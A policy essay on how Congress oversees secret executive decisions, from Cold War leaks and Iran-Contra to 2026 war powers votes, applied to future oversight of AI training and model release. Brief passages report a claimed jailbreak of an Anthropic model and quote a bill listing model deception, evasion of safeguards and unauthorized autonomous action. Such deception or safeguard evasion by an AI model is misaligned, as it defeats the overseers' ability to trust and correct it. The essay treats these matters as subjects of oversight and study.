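On January 6, 1953, Wheeler took the extract on an overnight train to Washington and read it in his berth. The next morning he took the envelope he thought contained the extract to the toilet and forgot it behind a pipe. By the time he realized his mistake, another man was inside, so Wheeler climbed onto a washstand and watched him through a grate until he could get the envelope back. When he opened it a little later, the extract was gone.

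The FBI took the railroad car apart and asked track inspectors to search the line, but never found the pages. Investigators thought Wheeler had probably failed to put the pages back after reading them and that they had gone out with the trash, but could not rule out theft by a foreign agent.

Most of the committee's members had not known the history existed. In a closed session, Senator Eugene Millikin asked Borden whether he was supposed to shoot him. Borden answered, "Shoot me or fire me," and the committee fired him. Wheeler received a reprimand but kept working on weapons because the commission thought he was too valuable to lose.

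The loss is weak evidence that Congress is careless, because no legislator lost the document and Wheeler belonged to the commission's own weapons program. But the committee's staff created the document. They took pieces of the secret that had been spread among many files and put them in order to make a persuasive case. Overseers of AI compute would have the same reason to write a clear account of exactly how a model could cause harm.

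### The Iran assessment

On June 21, 2025, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" them. An early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that they had set Iran's nuclear program back only a few months. Late on June 23, officials posted the assessment to CAPNET, a system for sharing classified information with Congress. CNN and the *New York Times* reported parts of it the next afternoon.

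The White House decided to post less classified information on CAPNET. One official complained that the assessment leaked almost immediately after being posted there, according to Axios' *Trump to limit sharing classified info with Congress after leak* (2025). Trump blamed Democrats and called for their prosecution, Common Dreams (2025) reported.

The timing is poor evidence that Congress leaked the assessment. The Defense Intelligence Agency had put it together within 24 hours of the bombing, so officials in the executive branch also had it shortly before the leak. CNN cited seven people briefed on the assessment, according to Fox News. Even the Republican representative Michael McCaul said that the agency might be to blame, NOTUS reported.

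On June 27 the House Intelligence Committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat wrote to the attorney general and the FBI's director that they were "aware of no evidence suggesting who was the source" (Crawford and Himes 2025). They asked for an investigation, promised to review their committee's security, and said they expected the agencies to keep sharing information as the law required.

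Trump's first administration had done something similar in 2020. John Ratcliffe, then the director of national intelligence, ended in-person briefings for Congress on election security and offered only written reports, which don't let legislators ask questions. He said that members had leaked within minutes of a briefing, according to the Washington Times (2020). In both cases, an accusation was enough to reduce what overseers could learn. Officials who would rather not answer to Congress can therefore benefit from a leak, whoever is responsible for it.

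### How the risk grows with each reader

Suppose each of *n* people who know a secret has an independent probability *p* of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 percent, the chance is about 8 percent with eight people and about 39 percent with fifty. Over ten years, the chance with eight people rises to about 55 percent.

Nobody knows the value of *p*, but the formula helps show how much each additional reader raises the risk of a leak. If only five keyholders knew a secret, telling eight legislators would raise the yearly risk from about 5 percent to 12 percent. If 85 people already knew, as with the NSA employees whom Michael Hayden briefed on warrantless surveillance, telling eight more would raise it only from about 57 percent to 61 percent. A large training run involves many engineers, so most of its secrets would be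 closer to the second case.

In practice, people affect one another. A program that outrages one committee member will probably outrage several. For a given *p*, this clustering lowers the chance of at least one leak below what the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where fifty people always leaked together or not at all, the risk would be 1 percent.

Other effects raise the risk. Someone in a group of fifty may expect to get away with a leak that would be too risky in a group of eight, so *p* may rise as the group grows. An early story can also prompt officials to leak a correction. And if all the readers use one computer system, a single intruder can take everything, even if no reader leaks.

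### A decision or a recipe

Most of the leaks described above revealed a decision or a judgment, such as a plan to act against Noriega or a disappointing damage report. Such leaks can ruin an operation or embarrass a government, but they don't teach readers how to do anything. But the main points of Wheeler's extract, which he later summarized in five short lines, together showed how to get from an atomic bomb to a far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

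People who leak to the press usually want to win an argument, impress a reporter or expose wrongdoing. They can do this by revealing that keyholders approved a dangerous run, without publishing the test transcripts. Press leaks are therefore weak evidence of how well legislators would protect a usable method. Theft, spying and carelessness matter more for that kind of secret, and Pozen's study deliberately excludes disclosures to foreign powers.

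Congress already has rules that protect documents better than Wheeler did. The Congressional Research Service explains that the House may store Top Secret material only in a certified secure room, and that senators may not keep it in their personal offices. Staff record who receives particular documents. If overseers of AI compute used a similar room, a physicist or engineer would read the evidence there and leave it behind.

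Reading rooms are good at preventing someone from carrying off thousands of pages, but less good at protecting a short idea. According to the Pentagon's report, Sylvia briefed a reporter from notes he had taken while reading a secret document. Banning notes would make it harder to leak this way, but also harder for honest overseers to check what they had read. Overseers could instead leave their notebooks in the room, though a good engineer might still remember five lines of what they read.

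Redaction can remove those lines before most people see the file. If a model wrote working attack code, overseers could read the request, the test score and an expert's opinion, with the code blacked out. But whoever redacts a file controls what its readers learn. Borden's staff thought the technical details were essential to their case because they wanted to show that scientists had considered part of the successful design as early as 1946. A few technical staff should therefore compare a random sample of redacted pages with the originals.

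Tiered access combines these methods by giving more people the less dangerous facts. The House Intelligence Committee already does this when a representative from outside the committee asks for its files. It can refuse, give a briefing, or allow partial or full access. For a training run, fifty legislators and aides might be divided like this:

| Readers | What they may see | Yearly chance that one of them leaks it, if *p* is 1% |
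|---|---|---|
| All fifty | That keyholders approved the run, and by what vote | 39% |
| Eight of the fifty | The reasons and the test scores | 8% |
| Three of the eight, with technical training | Complete transcripts, in the reading room | 3% |

These figures leave out the keyholders and the developer's employees, who would know the same secrets. Under this arrangement, the other forty-seven readers also depend on three people's understanding of the transcripts, so each party should choose at least one of the three.

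## Can legislators stop or change a secret decision?

Overseers who can keep a secret and understand it may still be unable to stop the decision. US law gives Congress no veto over covert action, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and *INS v. Chadha* would make it hard to give one to a committee. Legislators have to use weaker powers, which have worked best when an operation was still under way and the president needed more money for it.

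### Powers short of a veto

The simplest step legislators can take is to object in private. According to the Congressional Research Service, some observers believe a president would have to think carefully before going ahead if the briefed members objected. The president's caution would depend largely on what those members could do next.

Legislators could try to cut off the money, but the Gang of Eight can't do this alone. To stop Congress from refilling the CIA's contingency fund, the eight leaders would have to persuade the intelligence committees, which would mean first telling them about the operation. Congress can also write conditions into law, such as a spending cap, a forbidden purpose or an end date. It usually attaches them to a large spending bill that the president is reluctant to veto.

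The Senate can refuse to confirm officials. In early 2013, senators were still demanding the Justice Department's legal opinions on killing American citizens abroad with drones. President Obama gave the intelligence committees access to them the day before the confirmation hearing of John Brennan, his nominee to run the CIA, but the drone strikes continued. The Senate can use this power only when a job is open, and a president can avoid it by appointing an acting official, as Trump did with Bill Pulte in 2026.

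Finally, legislators can make the secret public, either through a formal procedure or by relying on their constitutional immunity.

### Publishing over a president's objection

The Senate's intelligence committee can vote to publish a secret, and the full Senate can decide the matter if the president objects. Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014) describes the procedure. Since 2004 the committee has had to consult the party leaders before it notifies the president. To object, the president must certify within five days that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. Nobody has to refer the objection to the Senate, and referral has no deadline. Once the objection is referred, the Senate must begin its closed debate on the fourth day and vote by the end of the ninth. It can release the material,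 keep it secret or send it back to the committee to decide.

If the committee notified the president on June 1 and referred an objection to the Senate on June 8, a Senate that met every day would have to vote by June 17, which is quick for Congress. The dispute can end earlier if the leaders broker a deal, the president withdraws part of the objection, or nobody refers the objection to the Senate.

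As of August 2013, the committee had never used the procedure, according to Anchorage Daily News (2013). Point of Order found a year later that the full Senate had apparently never voted under it. The committee published its summary on CIA interrogations in December 2014, only after months of negotiating redactions with the executive branch.

*Secret Sessions of the House and Senate* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) describes how the House intelligence committee can ask for a secret session if the president objects to the release of information. Trump approved the release of the Republican memo in 2018, so the committee did not need this procedure. He then objected to releasing the Democrats' reply, and the committee published a redacted version instead of asking the House to overrule him.

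Congress faced two such disputes before these procedures existed. In November 1975 President Gerald Ford asked the Senate not to publish the Church Committee's report on assassination plots. Senators discussed it in secret session and adjourned without a vote, and the committee released the report anyway. Two months later the House voted 246 to 124 to withhold the Pike Committee's report until the president approved it, but someone leaked it to the press.

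A single legislator can act much faster. Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, nobody outside Congress may question members about what they say in its proceedings. On the night of June 29, 1971, Senator Mike Gravel convened a subcommittee on public buildings, read aloud from the Pentagon Papers (a secret history of the Vietnam War), and put thousands of pages into the record. The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the clause protected what Gravel and his aides did at the hearing but not his arrangements with a private publisher.

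No official count of such disclosures exists, but Gravel's is still the standard example after more than fifty years. A chamber can still punish its own members despite the immunity. Under the Senate's rules, someone who reveals the intelligence committee's secrets may face censure, removal from the committee or expulsion. Ron Wyden could therefore have described the NSA's phone records program on the Senate floor without going to prison, but he might have lost access to future secrets.

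### Angola and the power of an empty fund

In July 1975, Ford approved secret CIA aid to two factions in Angola's civil war. The CIA told several congressional committees, as the law then required, and none of them stopped it. By December the agency had spent about $32 million and used up its reserve. The administration wanted $28 million more, which it planned to take from the defense budget.

Newspapers had reported the operation by then. On December 19 the Senate voted 54 to 22 to bar the money, and the House agreed in January by 323 to 99. Ford signed the spending bill in February 1976. That June, Congress passed the Clark Amendment, a broader ban on aid for military operations in Angola. Congress repealed it in 1985, and the next year the Reagan administration began sending covert aid to one of the same factions.

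The evidence that Congress ended this operation is strong, because the votes and laws are public and the CIA had no money to carry on. The case is weaker evidence for secret oversight, because the briefed committees had known for months but Congress acted only after the press exposed the program. By then, Cuban troops were helping the other side win.

### The Boland amendments

Congress next used this power when the CIA was arming the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's leftist Sandinista government. It imposed a series of restrictions named after Edward Boland, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. The first, in December 1982, passed the House 411 to 0 and barred the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua". The administration replied that its purpose was to stop arms from reaching rebels in El Salvador, and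 the aid continued.

A year later Congress capped the aid at $24 million, which was harder to reinterpret. In April 1984, news broke that the CIA had helped mine Nicaragua's harbors. Barry Goldwater, the Senate committee's Republican chairman and a supporter of the Contras, sent the CIA's director a furious letter saying he had not known about the mining. That October Congress barred the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from spending money to support the Contras' military operations, directly or indirectly.

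The CIA largely withdrew from supplying the Contras, which is good evidence that Congress can cut off an agency's money. But the war continued, and members of the president's staff found other people to pay for it. In 1986 Congress itself approved $100 million in new aid.

### Plans that officials reportedly dropped

The committees may have stopped some operations before they began. In 1983, reporters learned that the CIA had proposed overthrowing the military ruler of Suriname, a small country in South America, and had dropped the idea after the intelligence committees objected. But George Shultz, then the secretary of state, later wrote that he had also been appalled by the plan. The legislators may have stopped it, or only helped officials who already wanted to stop it.

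In 2004, *Time* reported that the Bush administration had considered secretly helping favored candidates in Iraq's election, and that the House Democratic leader, Nancy Pelosi, had objected strongly. The administration later said the president had decided against covert aid to individual candidates. Seymour Hersh reported in the *New Yorker* in 2005 that officials had gone ahead with covert help anyway, using people outside the CIA. Hersh relied on anonymous sources and the White House disputed the story, so nobody outside the government can be sure whether Pelosi's objection succeeded.

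Joe Biden, who served on the Senate committee under Reagan, said he had twice threatened to reveal "harebrained" covert plans. His account suggests that a private objection might be more effective when a legislator can threaten disclosure. But Biden had an interest in claiming credit, as did Peter Hoekstra when he told of persuading Bush.

These reports are much weaker evidence than the Angola votes. They also leave out the operations that legislators disliked and failed to stop. An essay republished by the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights found no evidence in press investigations or memoirs that the committees had used their powers to prevent, seriously modify or end the CIA's program to arm Syrian rebels. This assessment may be slightly too harsh, since the *Washington Post* reported in 2015 that the House committee had voted to cut as much as a fifth of the program's money. But the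 program ran until Trump ended it in 2017.

### Iran-Contra

The Iran-Contra affair combined two secret operations, and the administration avoided a different power of Congress in each. It got around the ban on spending by raising money elsewhere, and it prevented objections to the arms sales by not telling the committees.

In 1984, as Congress was cutting off aid to the Contras, Reagan told his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, to keep them together "body and soul". Saudi Arabia eventually gave the Contras $32 million and Taiwan $2 million. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the National Security Council staff, helped run a private supply network with Richard Secord, a retired general. Defenders of the network argued that the council's staff were not an agency "involved in intelligence activities", so the ban on aid did not apply to them.

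The arms sales began in August 1985. Lebanese militants with ties to Iran were holding Americans hostage, and Reagan hoped that Iran would help free them. Israel sent Iran 504 American-made antitank missiles over the next month, on the promise that the United States would replace them. In November the CIA helped deliver a shipment of antiaircraft missiles. The agency's deputy director then insisted on a finding, and on December 5 Reagan signed one intended to approve the CIA's part retroactively.

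On January 17, 1986, Reagan signed another finding, which authorized direct American sales and ordered the CIA's director not to tell Congress. Secord's network bought the missiles from the US government and sold them to Iran at a large markup. It made about $16 million in profit and spent at least $3.8 million of that on the Contras. A few hostages came home during the sales, but militants in Lebanon seized others.

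When legislators asked about press reports on North in 1985, McFarlane assured the House Intelligence Committee in writing that the staff had obeyed the Boland restrictions. In August 1986 committee members questioned North at the White House. He denied giving the Contras military help, and the committee dropped its inquiry. Its members had asked the right man about the right subject, but they had no documents to check his answer against.

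Nicaraguan soldiers exposed the supply network on October 5, 1986, when they shot down one of its cargo planes and captured a surviving American crew member. A Lebanese weekly revealed the Iran sales on November 3. By then, more than nine months had passed since the January finding and more than fourteen since the first Israeli shipment, and the committees had been told of neither. On November 21 the CIA's director, William Casey, gave the committees an incomplete and misleading account. The same day John Poindexter, McFarlane's successor, destroyed the signed December finding. Justice Department lawyers found a memo about the diverted profits in North's office the next day, and the attorney general announced the diversion on November 25. Poindexter resigned and Reagan fired North.

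Prosecutors charged fourteen people, and eleven pleaded guilty or were found guilty at trial. Appeals courts overturned the two most important convictions, those of North and Poindexter, because the testimony they gave Congress under immunity may have influenced witnesses at their trials. That testimony had helped Congress make the facts public. President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other people in December 1992, including McFarlane and former defense secretary Caspar Weinberger.

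Even reforming the notice rules took Congress two attempts. Bush became the first president to veto an intelligence authorization bill, then signed a nearly identical one in August 1991, according to Conner's *Intelligence Oversight*. Much of the Contras' money had come from requests to foreign governments and private citizens, and Bush objected partly to language that could have treated such a request as a covert action in itself.

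Congress's power over spending failed here because it restricted only American agencies' budgets, and the president's staff could use money from elsewhere. A similar control on compute would fail in the same way if a developer could finish a forbidden training run on someone else's chips.

### Who heard about the strikes of 2025 and 2026

Three recent military operations show how much notice legislators get when the government plans to acknowledge what it has done.

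| Operation | Whom officials told in Congress beforehand | Reason given for limiting notice |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, June 21, 2025 | Republican leaders and, briefly, Senator Chuck Schumer | Officials waited until the planes were safe |
| Raid on Venezuela, January 3, 2026 | Nobody | Leaks, uncertain timing, and a law enforcement purpose |
| Iran war, from February 28, 2026 | Seven of the Gang of Eight on the eve of the attack, after a briefing that week | None reported |

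Accounts of the first operation conflict. Jacobson (2026), of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, writes that the administration told Republicans but not Democrats. Axios' *Jeffries fumes at Trump for blindsiding Congress on Iran strikes* (2025) reports that Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, received a cursory notice in advance. His House counterpart, Hakeem Jeffries, complained of a "courtesy call" instead of the briefing he had requested. According to a report carried by KEYT, officials had tried several times to reach Jeffries before the strikes, but the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees heard only afterward. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that officials notified Congress once the planes were safely out.

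Officials deliberately told no one in Congress before the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Trump said, "Congress has a tendency to leak" (Michigan Public, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the raid a "trigger-based mission" because it required the right conditions, and officials could not say which night those would occur (The Washington Times, 2026).

That would explain why Rubio could not give a date, but not why he could not describe the plan. Senator Chris Coons pointed out that the forces had rehearsed for months, and Rubio answered that rehearsals help to show whether an option is feasible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio says Maduro capture was ‘trigger-based operation’*. A letter published by the Office of Senator Bennet (2026) also challenged the fear of leaks, citing Trump's statement that he spoke to oil companies "before and after"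 the operation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Democrats also accused Rubio of misleading them in earlier classified briefings about the military buildup.

Officials gave Congress more notice before the Iran war. *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (Gringlas, 2026) reports that Rubio briefed the Gang of Eight for an hour on February 24 and reached seven of them by phone on the night of the attack, while the armed services committees were notified after it began. But the briefing did not mention that the United States might try to overthrow Iran's government, according to a *New York Times* report summarized by Hvylya. If so, the eight leaders knew that a war might start without knowing its purpose.

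### Which notice rules applied

The covert action statute did not govern these operations, because the government did not intend to hide its role and Trump announced each attack himself. The statute also exempts traditional military activities, for which advance notice is not typical, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Telling the Gang of Eight before an open attack is therefore a custom.

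The War Powers Resolution of 1973 did apply. It requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, to report within 48 hours afterward, and to withdraw them within 60 days unless Congress approves. Jacobson concludes that not telling Congress before the Venezuela raid may have violated the duty to consult, though courts have given little guidance. Trump met the 48-hour reporting deadline for the June 2025 strikes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Issues* (2025).

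U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations* (2017) also requires written notice to the defense committees within 48 hours after certain operations to kill or capture people. Brookings (2020) gives a later wording that covers operations targeting a specific individual. Either version seems to cover a raid to seize Maduro, but neither would have required notice to Congress until the raid was over.

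### Ten votes and a bill for the war

The Iran war was public after its first night, so Congress could use every power it had. The 60-day limit fell at the beginning of May. On May 1, Trump wrote that he had complied because hostilities had "terminated," with no exchange of fire since April 7 (Lawfare, 2026). American strikes resumed on July 7. The Congressional Research Service had foreseen Trump's argument a year earlier, noting that if hostilities exist only while the two sides are shooting, they end whenever the shooting pauses.

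On June 23, on the tenth attempt, the Senate voted 50 to 48 to call for an end to the Iran war, with two Republicans absent, according to ABC13 Houston's *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution* (2026). The House had already agreed, so this was the first time since 1973 that both chambers had directed a president to withdraw forces from hostilities, according to Zengerle's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (2026). But the resolution never went to Trump for signature, so it probably had no legal force. The next day, the Senate rejected a binding version, according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026). In July, the House passed a second resolution and the Senate rejected a similar one, according to the Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026).

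The war did need new money, and on June 24, almost four months into the conflict, the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion, mostly for the war. The request included $21 billion for munitions and the factories that make them (Zengerle, 2026, *White House asks Congress for $87.6 billion, mostly for Iran war*). But the military had fought with weapons it already owned, so refusing the money would leave stockpiles low without undoing any strikes. In Angola, by contrast, the reserve had run out while the CIA still needed more money.

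In the war's first days, Senator Mark Warner, the intelligence committee's senior Democrat, said that Congress was irrelevant "because we’ve not used our power", as quoted by NOTUS. Voters did use their power in November, which they could do only because they knew about the war. Nearly three in four told pollsters that the war was a major factor in their vote, Curlee reports, and Trump's party lost both chambers.

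### Which AI decisions are slow enough?

Legislators had a real chance to affect the operations in Angola and Nicaragua because both went on for months and needed regular payments. The Venezuela raid was over in a night, and the forces that carried it out already had their budget. AI decisions also differ in how long they take to carry out and whether they need further funding along the way.

| Decision | Typical time to carry out | What it needs along the way | Could legislators still intervene? |
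|---|---|---|---|
| Build a large data center | Years | Money, power and permits | Yes |
| Train a very large model | Months | Chips and electricity throughout | Yes, if they hear early |
| Offer a finished model to the public | Hours or days | Computing power for as long as people use it | Mostly after it starts |
| Copy a finished model | Minutes or hours | Storage and a network connection | No |

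A model's weights can be copied quickly because they are just a large file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second would transfer it in about 27 minutes. If the copy goes to someone outside the keyholders' control, the keyholders cannot get it back by voting later.

A training run leaves more time, but not enough for Congress to legislate at its usual speed. The Senate voted to cut off the Angola operation about five months after Ford approved it, and took 115 days to pass its symbolic resolution on Iran. A 90-day training run would have finished before either vote. Briefed legislators could realistically object during the run, and perhaps threaten to publicize it, but could not count on passing a law to stop it.

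Congress cannot defund a company that trains models with its own money, but permission that expires could have the same effect. If keyholders authorized a 90-day run for 30 days at a time, the developer would need two renewals, and legislators could raise objections with the keyholders before each one. Unlike a war, which continues until Congress manages to stop it, the run would stop unless enough keyholders signed again.

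The rule would need careful drafting, given what happened to the Boland restrictions and the 60-day limit. A developer might pause a run and call the rest a new run, or describe the last stage as adjusting an existing model instead of training. The keyholders should therefore count all the computing that goes into a model, including any done before a pause, by another company or in another country.

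Keyholders must raise any objections to copying or releasing a model before training ends, because the developer can copy a finished model without asking them for more computing power. While the developer still needs another signature, keyholders can demand secure storage for the weights and a separate approval for release.

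## Does the arrangement fit AI, where companies hold many of the secrets?

AI keyholders do not exist yet, but in 2026 the US government began making secret decisions about particular AI models. Officials tested models before release, drove two of them offline, and asked leading companies to stop some of their research. Congress heard within days about the decision that a company fought in public, but it is much less clear what legislators knew about the decisions that companies accepted quietly.

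### A secret test and a voluntary review

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is mostly about defending computer networks, but its third section creates a secret way of judging AI models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for models' "advanced cyber capabilities". It also required them to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models qualify.

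A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development would be covered. If the model would be covered, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. If a developer planned to give a model to several banks on October 31, officials could start testing it on October 1. But if they found something alarming on October 30, the order would give them no power to stop the release. It expressly does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

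The order does not mention Congress. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for legislators and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. The intelligence committees might still be entitled to hear about the tests under the general duty to keep them informed of intelligence activities. But officials could argue that testing an American company's product is cyber defense and falls outside that duty.

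Hickok acknowledges that a published benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. That is a good reason to hide the test questions from the public, but it hardly justifies hiding the results from cleared legislators.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes other gaps. Major developers might refuse to take part, the threshold might leave out dangerous models, or 30 days might be too short. The order also relies on existing appropriations, and the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run a new clearinghouse for software flaws. If the agencies ask for more money, Congress could demand reports on the model tests in return.

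### The testing center stops publishing

Until June 2026, legislators without clearances could learn something about advanced models from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit. It had published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including one on May 1. A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the center. Hickok writes that the administration had asked it to stop publishing reports on its assessments.

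Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked two White House officials in a June 26 letter to let the center continue its work and, "to the extent possible", publish its research (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise. He argued that outside researchers build on the center's findings, and that its work on DeepSeek helps American businesses avoid unsafe models. Budd cited the newspaper as his source on the halt, so even a senator from the president's party was relying on press reports, at least in public.

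Congress was also losing a source of evidence, which Budd did not mention. Legislators can compare a published evaluation with a classified briefing. If the NSA told a committee that a model was harmless but the center had published results suggesting otherwise, a member with no technical training could see that somebody needed to explain the difference.

### Eighteen days in June

The government used a much stronger power before the voluntary review was running. Anthropic had given only a small group of partners access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security holes in software. In June it publicly released Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards. Within days, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it would need a license to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 abroad or to any foreign person in the United States, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign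 access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*.

Five Democratic senators wrote in a letter that the restriction covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*. The company could not immediately tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted. The Commerce Department fairly regularly sends companies private letters restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security called the breadth of this order unprecedented.

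The public got its information from other sources. Anthropic announced the order, and Bloomberg published a copy of Lutnick's letter. An unnamed official told Axios that another company had claimed to "jailbreak" Mythos (get around its safeguards). Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* that Amazon had warned the government about a possible way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and sells competing models, so outsiders could not easily guess its motives either.

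Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick. They asked what danger his department had seen, what analysis it had done and whether Anthropic's models differed from those of other companies. They wanted answers by the end of the following week. When Duncan reported on their letter, the government had still given no official explanation.

The administration and Anthropic reached an agreement after 18 days of talks, which the five senators complained had taken place behind closed doors. Whatever Congress had heard by then had not settled the basic questions. In their letter, the senators were still asking what standards the administration used, which laws it would rely on and which agencies made which decisions. One of the five was Mark Warner, who is among the best-informed people in Congress because he belongs to the Gang of Eight.

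The senators' best argument was that Congress had delegated the power to control exports to the executive branch, which therefore had to keep Congress "fully apprised" of how it used that power. Presidents' constitutional claims about covert action have little force when applied to a license requirement that exists only because Congress passed a law.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that under the June 2 order, the Commerce Department was supposed only to advise on the new tests. Ten days after the president disclaimed any licensing of AI models, the department imposed a license requirement under a different law. A committee that watched only the new review process would have missed that requirement.

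### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Companies and officials cooperated much more closely over cryptography, and the public heard nothing for months. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

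Three days earlier, the NSA had announced that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). But private conversations had begun in the summer, according to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

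Keyholders would face nearly the same question as in this case, which is whether a company should be allowed to use a very large amount of computing power to look for something dangerous. Here the government asked the companies to pause. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Anthropic had held off since October and that Google's research nearly stopped in November. Reuters's sources said OpenAI had also paused, though VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had.

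The NSA was also considering broader rules. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, companies might have to limit what their customers could do, and the agency might get a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

A first look would give the NSA the same conflict it has over unpatched software flaws, because the agency both protects American communications and breaks other countries' codes. It might learn of a weakness before the people who needed to fix it, and have a reason to delay telling them.

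VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the government's handling of the encryption problem looks like "smart, proactive thinking". His account doesn't name the models or explain why officials objected to them. It therefore gives Congress good reason to ask questions, but is weak evidence of how many models officials stopped or whether they were right to do so.

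If VandeHei is correct, a review that the president described as voluntary had become closer to a permission system. Companies might go along with it because they agree with the NSA, or because they saw what happened to Anthropic in June.

### Were the intelligence committees told?

No public report found by early December 2026 shows whether officials told the intelligence committees about the cryptography findings, the pause or the rejected models. Most of the committees' briefings are secret and members cannot discuss them, so the committees may have known all along, but the public has no record of any briefing date or objection.

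More is known about what companies were told. Eight technology companies joined the NSA's warning after private briefings, according to an Axios report quoted in Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026). Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said, "Yes, we were briefed on something."

| Who | When they learned of the cryptography findings |
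|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | While testing models, in the months before December |
| NSA and CAISI | From the summer, according to VandeHei |
| Cloudflare | Before or around the December 2 warning |
| The public | December 2, in outline |
| Intelligence committees | No public report found |

Voters can therefore find out that the head of an internet company got a briefing, but not whether the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee did. Congress could fix this without revealing any mathematics by requiring the NSA to record the date of each briefing about a model or research project the agency had delayed, and to publish the dates six months later. Voters would then know whether their representatives had a chance to object. Waiting six months would keep a sudden run of briefings from alerting attackers.

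### What the pending bills would give Congress

On the day Trump signed the order, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill covers the Defense Department's riskiest uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, support for lethal targeting and cyber operations that affect outside systems. An official ranking no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve each such application in writing before anyone used it in a real operation.

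The department would have to notify both armed services committees at least 15 days before it first deployed a category of these applications. The notice would describe the tests and safeguards and identify the people accountable. If the department planned to begin using AI on March 20 to recommend targets, its notice would be due by March 5. In "extraordinary circumstances" it could wait until March 22, two days after deployment, but would have to explain the delay.

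This closely resembles Deeks's proposed AI Determination, but with a lower-ranking signer and a firm deadline instead of the word "timely". Sending one notice per category addresses Patel's worry that battlefield AI would produce an endless stream of reportable decisions. But it also creates a loophole, because on a literal reading the department could later replace the targeting model with a far more capable one without sending a new notice.

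S. 4656 also defines "materially concerning model behavior" to include deception, unauthorized autonomous action, evasion of safeguards, greater ability to carry out cyberattacks, and automated research toward more powerful AI. The definition covers only behavior not previously disclosed to the department. Any law on AI secrets could borrow this list, because it would require people to report what a model does even when no official has made a decision about it. The 15-day notice to Congress, however, concerns deployments, so a model that deceived its testers during development would not trigger it.

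Other bills are broader. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, supported Trump's order but wants reviews to be mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*. The administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews and dropped the idea. Hawley's bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would assign the reviews to the Energy Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three more proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

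| Proposal | Main provisions | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|
| S. 4656 (Gillibrand) | Written approval of risky military AI; 15 days' notice to two committees | Defense Department |
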